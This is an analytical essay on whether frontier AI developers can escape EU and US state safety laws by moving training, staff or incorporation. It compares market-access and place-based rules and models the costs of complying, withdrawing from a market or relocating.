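# Regulatory arbitrage and the relocation of frontier AI development

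## What regulatory arbitrage is and which AI rules now differ

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity itself stays much the same. In finance, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Regulatory arbitrage exploits a difference in law instead, and the gain is the avoided cost of complying with the stricter rule. Companies have long done this with tax, banking and privacy law. It has become a possibility in artificial intelligence since 2025, because the European Union and some American states now impose obligations on frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability), while other places impose few or none.

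*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from United Nations University, likens regulatory arbitrage to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. It warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to places with fewer restrictions, but it names no developer that has done so. The comparison is incomplete because a ship moves its cargo, crew and flag together, while an AI company can put its chips in one country, keep its researchers in another and incorporate in a third.

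### What counts as arbitrage

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) collects legal scholars' definitions of regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer defines it as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its regulatory treatment. His example is a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although its business would be the same under Delaware law and better governed. Annelise Riles distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses a difference between the laws of two places, from categorical arbitrage, which uses a difference between two legal categories for things that work alike. Facebook used jurisdictional arbitrage in 2018. Shortly before the EU's new data-protection law took effect, it changed its terms to move the handling of 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was looser.

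A frontier developer would be engaging in jurisdictional arbitrage if it trained its models abroad to avoid a domestic safety law, and in categorical arbitrage if it kept a training run just under a legal size threshold.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from both compliance and evasion. A developer complies when it changes its activity to fit a rule, for example by running the tests a law requires. In arbitrage, it keeps the activity the same and changes which rule applies. Evasion means breaking a rule that still applies, usually with some concealment. The line between evasion and lawful avoidance can be so thin that the legal scholar Leo Katz, whom Pollman cites, coined "avoision" for the cases in between.

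The trade in AI chips provides an example of arbitrage and an alleged example of evasion. American export controls (government limits on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad) restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers found they could rent computing power on those same chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. This was arbitrage, because training on a rented chip in a third country is much the same activity as training on one at home. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped to get restricted chips into China. If the allegations are true, that was evasion, because the export controls already covered the act.

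Market withdrawal, which means ceasing to offer a product in a territory or never launching it there, also falls outside the definition. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a Washington panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements could lead some services to pull out of states where compliance becomes too difficult. A company that does this avoids the rule by giving up its customers there. Its activity in that territory stops, which hurts the company and perhaps the territory but does not circumvent the law.

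### The test of motive

The remaining moves, those made for other reasons, are hard to identify because from outside they can look exactly like arbitrage. If a company builds a data centre in a country with light AI rules and very cheap electricity, an observer may not be able to tell which of the two drew it there.

A frontier developer's move counts as regulatory arbitrage only if it would not have happened without the difference in rules. The chapter *The Concept of Regulatory Arbitrage* includes the same causal element in its definition, which describes economic agents who structure their activities around different levels of regulation *because* those levels carry different costs and benefits. The test holds everything except the rules fixed, including power prices, investors and the supply of engineers. If the developer would still have moved under identical rules in both places, the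 move was not arbitrage, even if the lighter rules turned out to be convenient.

"Everything else" needs some care, since cheap power often depends partly on law. One country may let a developer install a gas turbine within months, while another takes years to issue the permit. A developer that chooses the faster country is arbitraging planning law, and AI rules may have played no part in its decision. The test here concerns rules on frontier AI.

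Developers usually have more than one reason to relocate, so whether a move counts as regulatory arbitrage depends on how close the choice was without the compliance saving. Suppose that a foreign site saves a developer $300 million a year on electricity and $5 million on compliance with AI law. The developer would have moved for the electricity alone. If the foreign site instead cost $2 million a year more than the domestic one before compliance, the same $5 million would change the decision. We can therefore learn little from the size of the compliance saving unless we also know how the sites' other costs differ.

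We also can't rely on a company's own account of its reasons. A developer lobbying against a bill has reason to exaggerate how readily it would leave, and one that has already left has reason to attribute the move to other factors, such as electricity. The developer's behaviour is better evidence. We can check whether it moved before or after the law, whether rivals outside the law's reach made the same move, and whether it moved only the part of its business that the law affected.

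A training cluster that moves purely for cheap power still leaves the reach of any rule that applied because of its location. The motive for the move matters a great deal to a legislator deciding whether to soften a law, because softening it can only bring back the activity that the law drove out, which is the law's leakage. The motive matters much less to someone concerned with whether any government can inspect a dangerous model.

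### What a developer can move

Pollman asks why there is not more regulatory arbitrage, given the many differences between laws. Part of her answer is that a company can seldom pick out one favourable law, because the law comes bundled with the rest of a legal system and with a particular supply of capital and skilled people. How much this bundling constrains an AI company depends on which part of the company is moving.

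A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Training sets these weights. In the main phase, pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of fragments of text while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Later phases use examples and rewards to make the model useful. Compute is the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic for training. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

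Laws use training compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that capability has risen fairly predictably with compute and data, and that regulators can tell which companies are training the largest models by tracking the best chips, which are scarce and expensive. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while American laws and bills tend to set theirs at 10²⁶. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total, passing the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. A company at the frontier is therefore unlikely to avoid the European threshold by trimming its training run. Caputo adds that developers can also gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which a count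 of training compute may miss.

A frontier developer can move six things more or less separately.

- Moving training compute means building or renting data centres elsewhere, with the power supply to run them and, for controlled chips, permission to send them there.
- Moving model weights means copying a file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive, so the obstacles are security and law.
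- Moving staff and headquarters means visas, offices and schools, and persuading researchers whom every competitor wants to hire that they should live somewhere else.
- Moving products means changing the markets in which the company offers its models.
- Moving incorporation means changing the state or country whose company law governs the firm. It takes votes and filings, and no chip or engineer has to go anywhere.
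- Moving capital means raising money from investors elsewhere, or holding profits and ownership there. Apple kept billions in profits in subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish law, Pollman recounts, and shifted the arrangement to Jersey when Ireland cracked down.

Relocation, in the sense used from here on, covers training, staff, headquarters and incorporation. Each is a separate move with separate legal effects.

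### The rules in December 2026

The European Union imposes the heaviest duties now in force. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes two tiers. Any provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against attack. The legal text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, adds a duty to evaluate the model. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

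These duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine model providers followed a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026); the postponement that the EU adopted in July 2026 concerns high-risk uses of AI. Under the penalty clause, European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined for infringing the rules intentionally or negligently, ignoring a request for information, or refusing the Commission access to a model. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was pressing the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Uuk also summarises an open letter's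 complaint that the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. Enforcement matters for arbitrage because developers have little reason to move to avoid rules that are only lightly enforced.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both centre on published safety plans and incident reports. Utah's HB 286 would have imposed similar duties on developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026 with a law centred on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI (Broadband Breakfast,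 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The federal government has handled this pressure without a statute. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, normally takes an act of Congress, and there is still no comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith's account of 2 December. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 instead works indirectly, by setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

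The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The other sponsor, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues note, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. For a developer thinking of moving between states, the original bill would have removed most differences on those three subjects. The new outline would raise the laxest states to a federal minimum and leave California free to stay above it.

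Britain has no statute specifically for frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a policy of leaving existing regulators to oversee AI at the point of use. It also reports that the government elected in 2024 had promised legislation but had not delivered it when the paper was written. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

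Selected frontier-AI rules in early December 2026, without California's 2026 additions or Illinois SB 315:

| Jurisdiction | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission; Legal 500 |
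| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Statute as signed in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Statute as signed in December 2025, with the amendments agreed at signing |
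| United States, federal | No comprehensive statute; an executive order directs challenges to state AI laws | Order of 11 December 2025 | None for developers under the order | Keith; Broadband Breakfast |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute; existing regulators oversee uses of AI | No date | None specific to frontier models | Ritchie and colleagues; government update of September 2026 |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public generative-AI services able to sway opinion | 15 August 2023 | No ceiling of its own; regulators apply the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws and can suspend a service | Interim Measures of 2023 |
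| United Arab Emirates | No statute aimed at frontier models | No date | None specific to frontier models | Position at the end of 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | No statute aimed at frontier models | No date | None specific to frontier models | Position at the end of 2025 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. California's fines can add up over several violations, but it would take hundreds to reach the European maximum. If only fines mattered, developers would have much more reason to leave Europe than California.

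Whether a developer can escape a law in the table by moving depends on the law's connecting factor, the fact that brings a company under it, such as selling, training, having staff or being incorporated in the territory. The European Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established, according to the amended text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer could therefore move its headquarters, chips and incorporation to Abu Dhabi and still have the same duties under the Act for as long as it offered its models in the Union. Each of the other rules also has to be checked for which of the six movable things it depends on.

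## Rules tied to selling in a market and rules tied to building in a place

The European Act depends on only one of the six things a developer can move, its products. It is a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the territory, wherever they built it. A place-based rule applies because the activity, staff or equipment is in the territory. A developer can avoid a place-based rule such as a data centre building permit by building somewhere else, but it can avoid a market-access rule only by giving up customers in the territory. The American state laws mix the two kinds, so their exact wording matters.

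### Who counts as a provider in the European Union

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that paid an Emirati firm to train its model and then sold the model in France under its own brand would therefore still be the provider.

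A company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, which includes supplying it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This covers a free chatbot if the company runs it to win paying customers. It also covers online access to a model on servers in Texas, even if European customers only exchange text with it and the weights never leave the United States. Cooley's *EU AI Act Does It Affect Your Organization or Not* points out that the EU's data-protection law and its laws on online platforms also apply to companies abroad, so large technology companies are already familiar with rules of this kind.

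A provider from outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives the regulator a contact in Europe, but may have few or no assets. Providers of openly released models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

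Moving training abroad might seem most useful for avoiding copyright restrictions, because copyright law normally applies country by country. A developer could copy European books onto servers in a country that allows it and sell only the finished model in Europe. Under Recital 106 of the Act, any provider that places a model on the Union market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer standards elsewhere. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a statute. The binding duty, in Article 53, is to have the policy. An author who wanted to sue over copying in Abu Dhabi would still have to persuade a European court that European copyright law covered it.

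The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, or to models that exist solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. A company planning a European launch must still notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can happen before training ends, and must document how it trained the model. A company with no plan to launch in Europe does not have to notify the Commission.

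### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition sets no conditions on where the training happened, where the developer has its offices or where its customers live, so the trigger is development anywhere. The legislature could have written a market-access rule instead, like the older Californian law described in the bill's digest, which requires developers to publish information about their training data when they make a generative AI system available to Californians.

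Read literally, SB 53 would require a large developer in Abu Dhabi with no Californian staff or customers to send risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a court would probably read it more narrowly. Californian courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should, and they can hear a case against a company only if it has some connection to California. In practice, SB 53 applies to developers with a headquarters, researchers or customers in California, including most of the leading American ones.

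SB 53 counts affiliated companies' revenue together, so a developer cannot get below the $500 million threshold for large developers by splitting itself up, but it does not count their training together. A parent company in San Francisco could therefore put all its training into a Gulf subsidiary and argue that only the subsidiary had "trained" anything. That argument would be weak if people in San Francisco had planned and ordered the run, because the definition also covers a company that "initiated the training."

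New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but it has an explicit territorial scope. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the act, limits it to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Developing a model in New York is therefore enough, and so is selling it there, because deploying means making a model available to a third party. The bill does not define "operating", but the word plausibly covers a model that a company runs for its own staff in a New York office.

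The words "in part" could matter a great deal, because a company that trained its model in Abu Dhabi but had one engineer refining it from Brooklyn might well have developed it partly in New York. But the scope clause applies to models rather than companies, so a developer that sells one model in New York and keeps another entirely out of the state has no obligations under the act for the second model.

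Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law's main novelty is an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that went through the legislature, defines a frontier developer much as California does, without mentioning a place. But its registration clause is territorial, requiring a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or runs a frontier model even partly in Illinois. New York has an almost identical duty, and in both states sales, development or presence alone is enough to trigger it.

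Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models both in those states and nationwide. This is right as long as developers keep selling in those states. A company with its offices and servers in Texas would still have to comply to serve customers in New York and Chicago.

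### How far an American state can regulate other states' companies

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law, and they call this doctrine the dormant Commerce Clause. They strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses and, much less often, laws that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. Businesses have also argued that a state law is invalid whenever it controls, in practice, what people do in other states.

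The Supreme Court rejected that last argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs confined in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost of rebuilding barns. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them, since Californian farmers had to meet the same standard, but argued that it was invalid because it effectively regulated farming elsewhere. None of the nine justices accepted that such an effect makes a law automatically invalid, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the case.

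A frontier-AI law that applies to models sold in the state works much like the pork law. The developer can train wherever it likes, but has to meet the state's conditions to sell in that state. *Ross* therefore makes it easier for a state to keep regulating a developer that has left. SB 53 doesn't specify its territorial reach, but if that ever caused trouble in court, California could rewrite the law to cover any developer whose models Californians can use.

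A state's power to regulate out-of-state companies still has limits. The Court split five to four on the outcome, and the four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the burden on interstate trade was excessive. A developer could make that claim against a future state law that required it to redesign its models. The claim would be weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, which costs far less than rebuilding thousands of barns. The Court also distinguished an older case about an Illinois takeover law that applied directly to deals between people with no connection to Illinois. If California tried to enforce SB 53 against a developer with no staff, servers or customers in the state, the dispute would resemble the Illinois case.

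New York's drafters avoided this problem by writing a territorial link into the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the narrower scope may help the act survive legal challenges. Congress could still override the act, since it can override state laws whatever their territorial link. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's laws could both conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

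### Why moving does not defeat a market-access rule

A developer that moves from Paris to Abu Dhabi keeps its duties for the models it sells in France and must also appoint a representative. Its competitors have the same duties wherever they are based, so this law does not put a developer that stays in Paris at a disadvantage in the European market against one in Abu Dhabi. A place-based rule would, because the competitor in Abu Dhabi could sell to the same customers without complying.

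Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues that companies that comply with a European rule in order to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow the same rule everywhere, even though no other government requires it. She calls this the Brussels effect. Even without this effect, Article 2 makes relocation useless for a developer that wants European customers. The Brussels effect would affect whether the developer's customers in other countries get the same protection, and how much the developer would save by leaving Europe.

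In her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect* and her 2020 book of the same name, Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: market size, regulatory capacity, stringent standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. The EU has the market size, with about 450 million mostly well-off people. Ritchie and colleagues judge that Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", so a developer might be more willing to skip Britain than to change its product for it.

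Regulatory capacity means the expertise and powers to enforce a rule. The AI Office has broad formal powers and has started to use them. It also needs engineers who can judge the quality of a developer's safety evaluation, and it competes for them with companies that pay much more. I think this condition is partly met.

The effect also requires Europe's standards to be the strictest, since a company with a single worldwide policy has to follow the most demanding standard. The EU's standards are the strictest for most duties, but SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, and Illinois requires an outside audit every year. A developer with one global policy would take those parts of its policy from the American states.

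Bradford's condition of inelastic targets requires that the people or things that trigger a rule cannot easily move away from it. Capital is elastic because investors can move it abroad within a day if a country taxes it heavily. Consumers are inelastic because hardly anyone would emigrate to use a different chatbot. The AI Act meets the condition for models on sale in Europe, because the customers trigger the duties, but does not meet it at all for models with no customers. Some customers are more mobile than others. A French bank could have its Singapore office buy access to a model that the developer does not offer in Europe, but it would have to keep the work out of France for this to be much use.

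Non-divisibility means that the company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everywhere else. This is plainly true of pretraining. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, projected that a single training run would cost a billion dollars by 2027 if trends held. Nobody would pay for a second run just to give non-Europeans a model trained under laxer rules. Some of the Act's duties inherit this property:

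- A risk evaluation of the model tells the developer about the same model everywhere, and the developer cannot forget the results outside Europe.
- Security for the weights has to cover every copy, because a thief can take the least protected one.
- A decision to leave certain data out of training affects every user.

Other measures are easy to limit to one market. A developer can launch later in Europe, switch off a feature for European accounts or send incident reports only to Brussels. Facebook's 2018 change of terms shows that a company can put users under different legal regimes while running one service. So we should expect a Brussels effect for work on the model itself and a weaker one, or none, for things like launch dates, product features and incident reporting. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* supports the same expectation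 for compliance documents, since it recommends that companies consider SB 53 and the AI Act together.

European rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them or accept them as equivalent. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded some developers from liability for severe harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. As introduced, it let a developer meet those publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

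### What a market-access rule misses

The largest gap concerns internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before it sells access to anyone. The AI Act covers a provider's "own use in the Union" of AI systems, meaning complete tools that people can operate, but not of general-purpose models as such. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's Extra-Territorial Scope Part 2* (2024) also includes models supplied for own use in the EU, but the text of Article 2 does not support this broader reading. Article 2 covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place the models on the market.

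The gap is at least partly deliberate. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model from the duties on general-purpose models if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps with research is clearly outside those duties in an Abu Dhabi laboratory, and probably in a Paris laboratory too. This is less clear if the model also does work that the company's paying customers depend on, such as checking the public chatbot's answers.

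All three state laws go further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These duties don't depend on a sale, so the location of the developer's work matters again. A developer can take an internal model out of New York's scope, without losing customers there, by neither developing nor running it in the state. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the five main difficulties for its licensing scheme, and recommends regulating from early development instead of waiting for release.

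A developer can also sell an older model in Europe and offer a stronger one only elsewhere. The Act's duties on model providers apply to each model released in Europe, so they don't cover the stronger one. Another part of Article 2 partly closes this gap by covering providers and deployers of AI systems abroad when their systems' output is used in the Union. If a consultancy in Abu Dhabi ran the stronger model for a French client and sent the results to Paris, the Act's rules on systems could apply. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk would not, because they apply only to providers of models on the Union market.

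Openly released weights are harder to keep out of a market. Once a developer posts them on a public website, anyone in Europe can download them, and the Commission treats that as making the model available in the Union. The developer can forbid European use in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the company takes over the provider's duties and the original developer has none, even though the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

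Finally, a regulator may be unable to collect fines from a company its rules cover. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, so the Commission could not simply ask a court in Nevada to collect an unpaid fine. For example, France's data-protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office, €20 million in 2022, and added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with its order. For most physical products, European authorities can pursue the importer instead, but Freshfields notes that the AI Act's importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

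This weakness matters less for a frontier developer with substantial business in Europe. It has assets there, even if they are only payments its customers owe, and the Commission can require it to withdraw the model from the market. Clearview had few European sales to lose, but a developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe has a strong reason to pay a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, especially if refusing would mean losing the European market.

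### A company in Nevada, Abu Dhabi, San Francisco, Paris and New York

Suppose a company incorporated in Nevada trains a model in Abu Dhabi using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its researchers work in San Francisco, it sells the model in Paris and New York, and it earns $2 billion a year. Assume it has no customers in California or Illinois and does no work in Illinois.

At the start, the company has duties under three laws. The AI Act applies because of Paris, so the company needs a representative in the Union and must meet the Act's other requirements, such as documentation and evaluations. The RAISE Act applies because of the New York sales. SB 53 applies because the company trained a frontier model and has staff in California. Its Nevada incorporation determines matters such as shareholders' rights but triggers none of the three laws. Each row of the table except the last shows what happens if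 the company then makes one change.

| Change | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporates in Abu Dhabi | No change | No change | No change |
| Moves training to Texas | No change | No change | No change |
| Moves the researchers to Abu Dhabi | No change | Text still covers it, but California's connection becomes very weak | No change |
| Stops offering models in Paris | No duties for new models | No change | No change |
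| Stops offering models in New York | No change | No change | Ends, unless it develops or operates the model there |
| Keeps its next model for internal use in San Francisco | No general-purpose-model duties for that model | Safety framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports still apply | Does not apply to that model |
| Moves the researchers to Abu Dhabi and stops selling in both cities | No duties for new models | Text still covers it, with little prospect of enforcement | Does not apply |

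Moving the researchers is the only relocation in the table that removes any significant legal duty, and it affects only Californian law. Even that result assumes the company has no Californian customers. A developer selling across the United States would have many, and California could rely on those sales to keep applying SB 53. The safety staff would probably lose more than the state, because SB 53's whistleblower protections are in California's labour code and an employee working in Abu Dhabi would have trouble invoking them.

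Details of the work could change several entries. If the company kept its next model off the market but let a small New York office use it for coding, the model would be operating partly in New York, and the RAISE Act would apply. If the San Francisco researchers controlled a training run in Abu Dhabi over the internet, SB 53 would still apply, because they would have initiated the training from California. SB 53 also requires a transparency report before the developer makes a new model available to any third party, and it doesn't require that party to be Californian. Read literally, this means a launch in Paris alone would trigger the requirement.

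## How a developer weighs complying, withdrawing and relocating

A developer that could escape a legal duty by moving still has to decide whether the move is worthwhile. That depends partly on the government, because a legislature can rewrite a law that a company has avoided. In 2025, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* described this interaction as a simple game.

### The game between a government and a company

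The basic game has one government and the companies it might regulate, with other countries' laws held fixed. The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police and agencies and can detect violations easily.

The companies then either comply or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules, hoping to keep their customers in the country they left. Lancieri and colleagues call this move "evasion", but "relocation" is a better word because the move need not break any law. Its difficulty depends largely on the product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad still has to bring the cars in through a port, where the government can seize them. Companies that sell over the internet avoid this problem, and online casinos have long served countries that ban them. Google scanned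 books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and then offered the service to European readers without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning.

Once companies have moved, the government can tolerate the loss or extend its law to cover what they do abroad. Congress extended American law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it kept in European data centres. The act requires American companies to hand over data in answer to a warrant, wherever they store it.

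A company that the extended law now covers can still comply or leave the market. Companies can anticipate such an extension, which is part of Lancieri and colleagues' explanation for why relocation is fairly rare even among digital firms. Paying to move a data centre makes little sense if the legislature can extend the law to cover it a year later.

The game can end in four ways in any one country:

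- The government does not regulate. This is likely if it thinks the harm is small or the cost of policing relocation is too high. In a shorter summary of the article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's.
- Companies comply. This is likely if moving costs more than complying, or if they expect the government to extend the law to reach them abroad.
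- Some companies comply and others relocate. This is likely if their businesses differ and the government lacks the skill, the foreign cooperation or the political will to pursue those that moved.
- Companies withdraw from the market. This is likely if adapting the product costs more than the market is worth and relocating would not help.

The EU AI Act was written from the start to cover foreign developers that serve European customers, so a developer cannot avoid it by relocating and must either comply or withdraw from the European market. The possible exception is copyright, because how it applies to training abroad is unsettled. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues instead that companies can still find opportunities for arbitrage despite the Act's territorial reach.

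Lancieri and colleagues attach no numbers to the game, so we can't use it to predict which outcome a particular law will produce. To predict that, we have to compare costs. The developer in the next two parts is invented, and its figures are illustrative.

### Complying or withdrawing under a market-access rule

Relocating alone saves a developer nothing under a market-access rule, which makes compliance a condition of selling in a market. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested this kind of rule as a remedy for "regulatory flight". The developer therefore has to compare the cost of complying with the profit it would lose by withdrawing from the market.

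Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, with 20% of that in Europe, and keeps half of its revenue after paying the cost of serving its customers. Withdrawal would cost it

$50 billion × 0.20 × 0.50 = $5 billion a year.

Withdrawing would cost the developer $5 billion a year, which is half its European revenue. If compliance costs $0.2 billion a year, leaving is 25 times as expensive as staying, and the developer should withdraw only if compliance costs more than $5 billion. The Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion here, which is also much less than the cost of withdrawing. But the developer could not treat the fine as an annual fee, because the Commission can also order it to take the model off the market.

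The 50% margin may look high. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned share sale, lets us compare it with a real developer's margin. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that margin, our developer would lose $1.1 billion a year by withdrawing, still more than five times its compliance cost. But an operating margin understates the loss, because it subtracts research and training costs that the developer would still have to pay after leaving Europe. For example, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, but this doesn't mean it could have dropped a fifth of its customers at no cost.

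The result is more sensitive to market size. With the same 50% margin and a duty costing $0.2 billion a year, the developer breaks even when a market supplies 0.8% of its revenue. It would withdraw from a smaller market rather than comply. But if the smaller country copies a law the developer already follows elsewhere, complying could add almost no cost.

The developer can also keep its existing products in Europe and hold back a new one. Suppose a new model would add 10% to its European profit, or $0.5 billion a year. Launching six months late would cost it $0.25 billion, about as much as a year of compliance. A developer might well delay a launch because of a rule that would not make it leave Europe.

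### Staying or moving under a place-based rule

Relocation can save money under a place-based rule, but the saving arrives year by year while most of the cost comes at the start. To compare them, the developer needs the saving's present value, which is what the future savings are worth today. A saving of *C* every year forever has a present value of *C*/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, avoiding a duty on data centres that costs $0.2 billion a year is therefore worth $2 billion. If moving the data centres costs $10 billion, the developer should stay. Moving would save money overall only if the duty cost more than $1 billion a year.

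A $10 billion move isn't extravagant compared with what a frontier developer can spend on computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, so $10 billion would cover a little over three months. A developer with contracts like this might also have to keep paying for its old site after moving.

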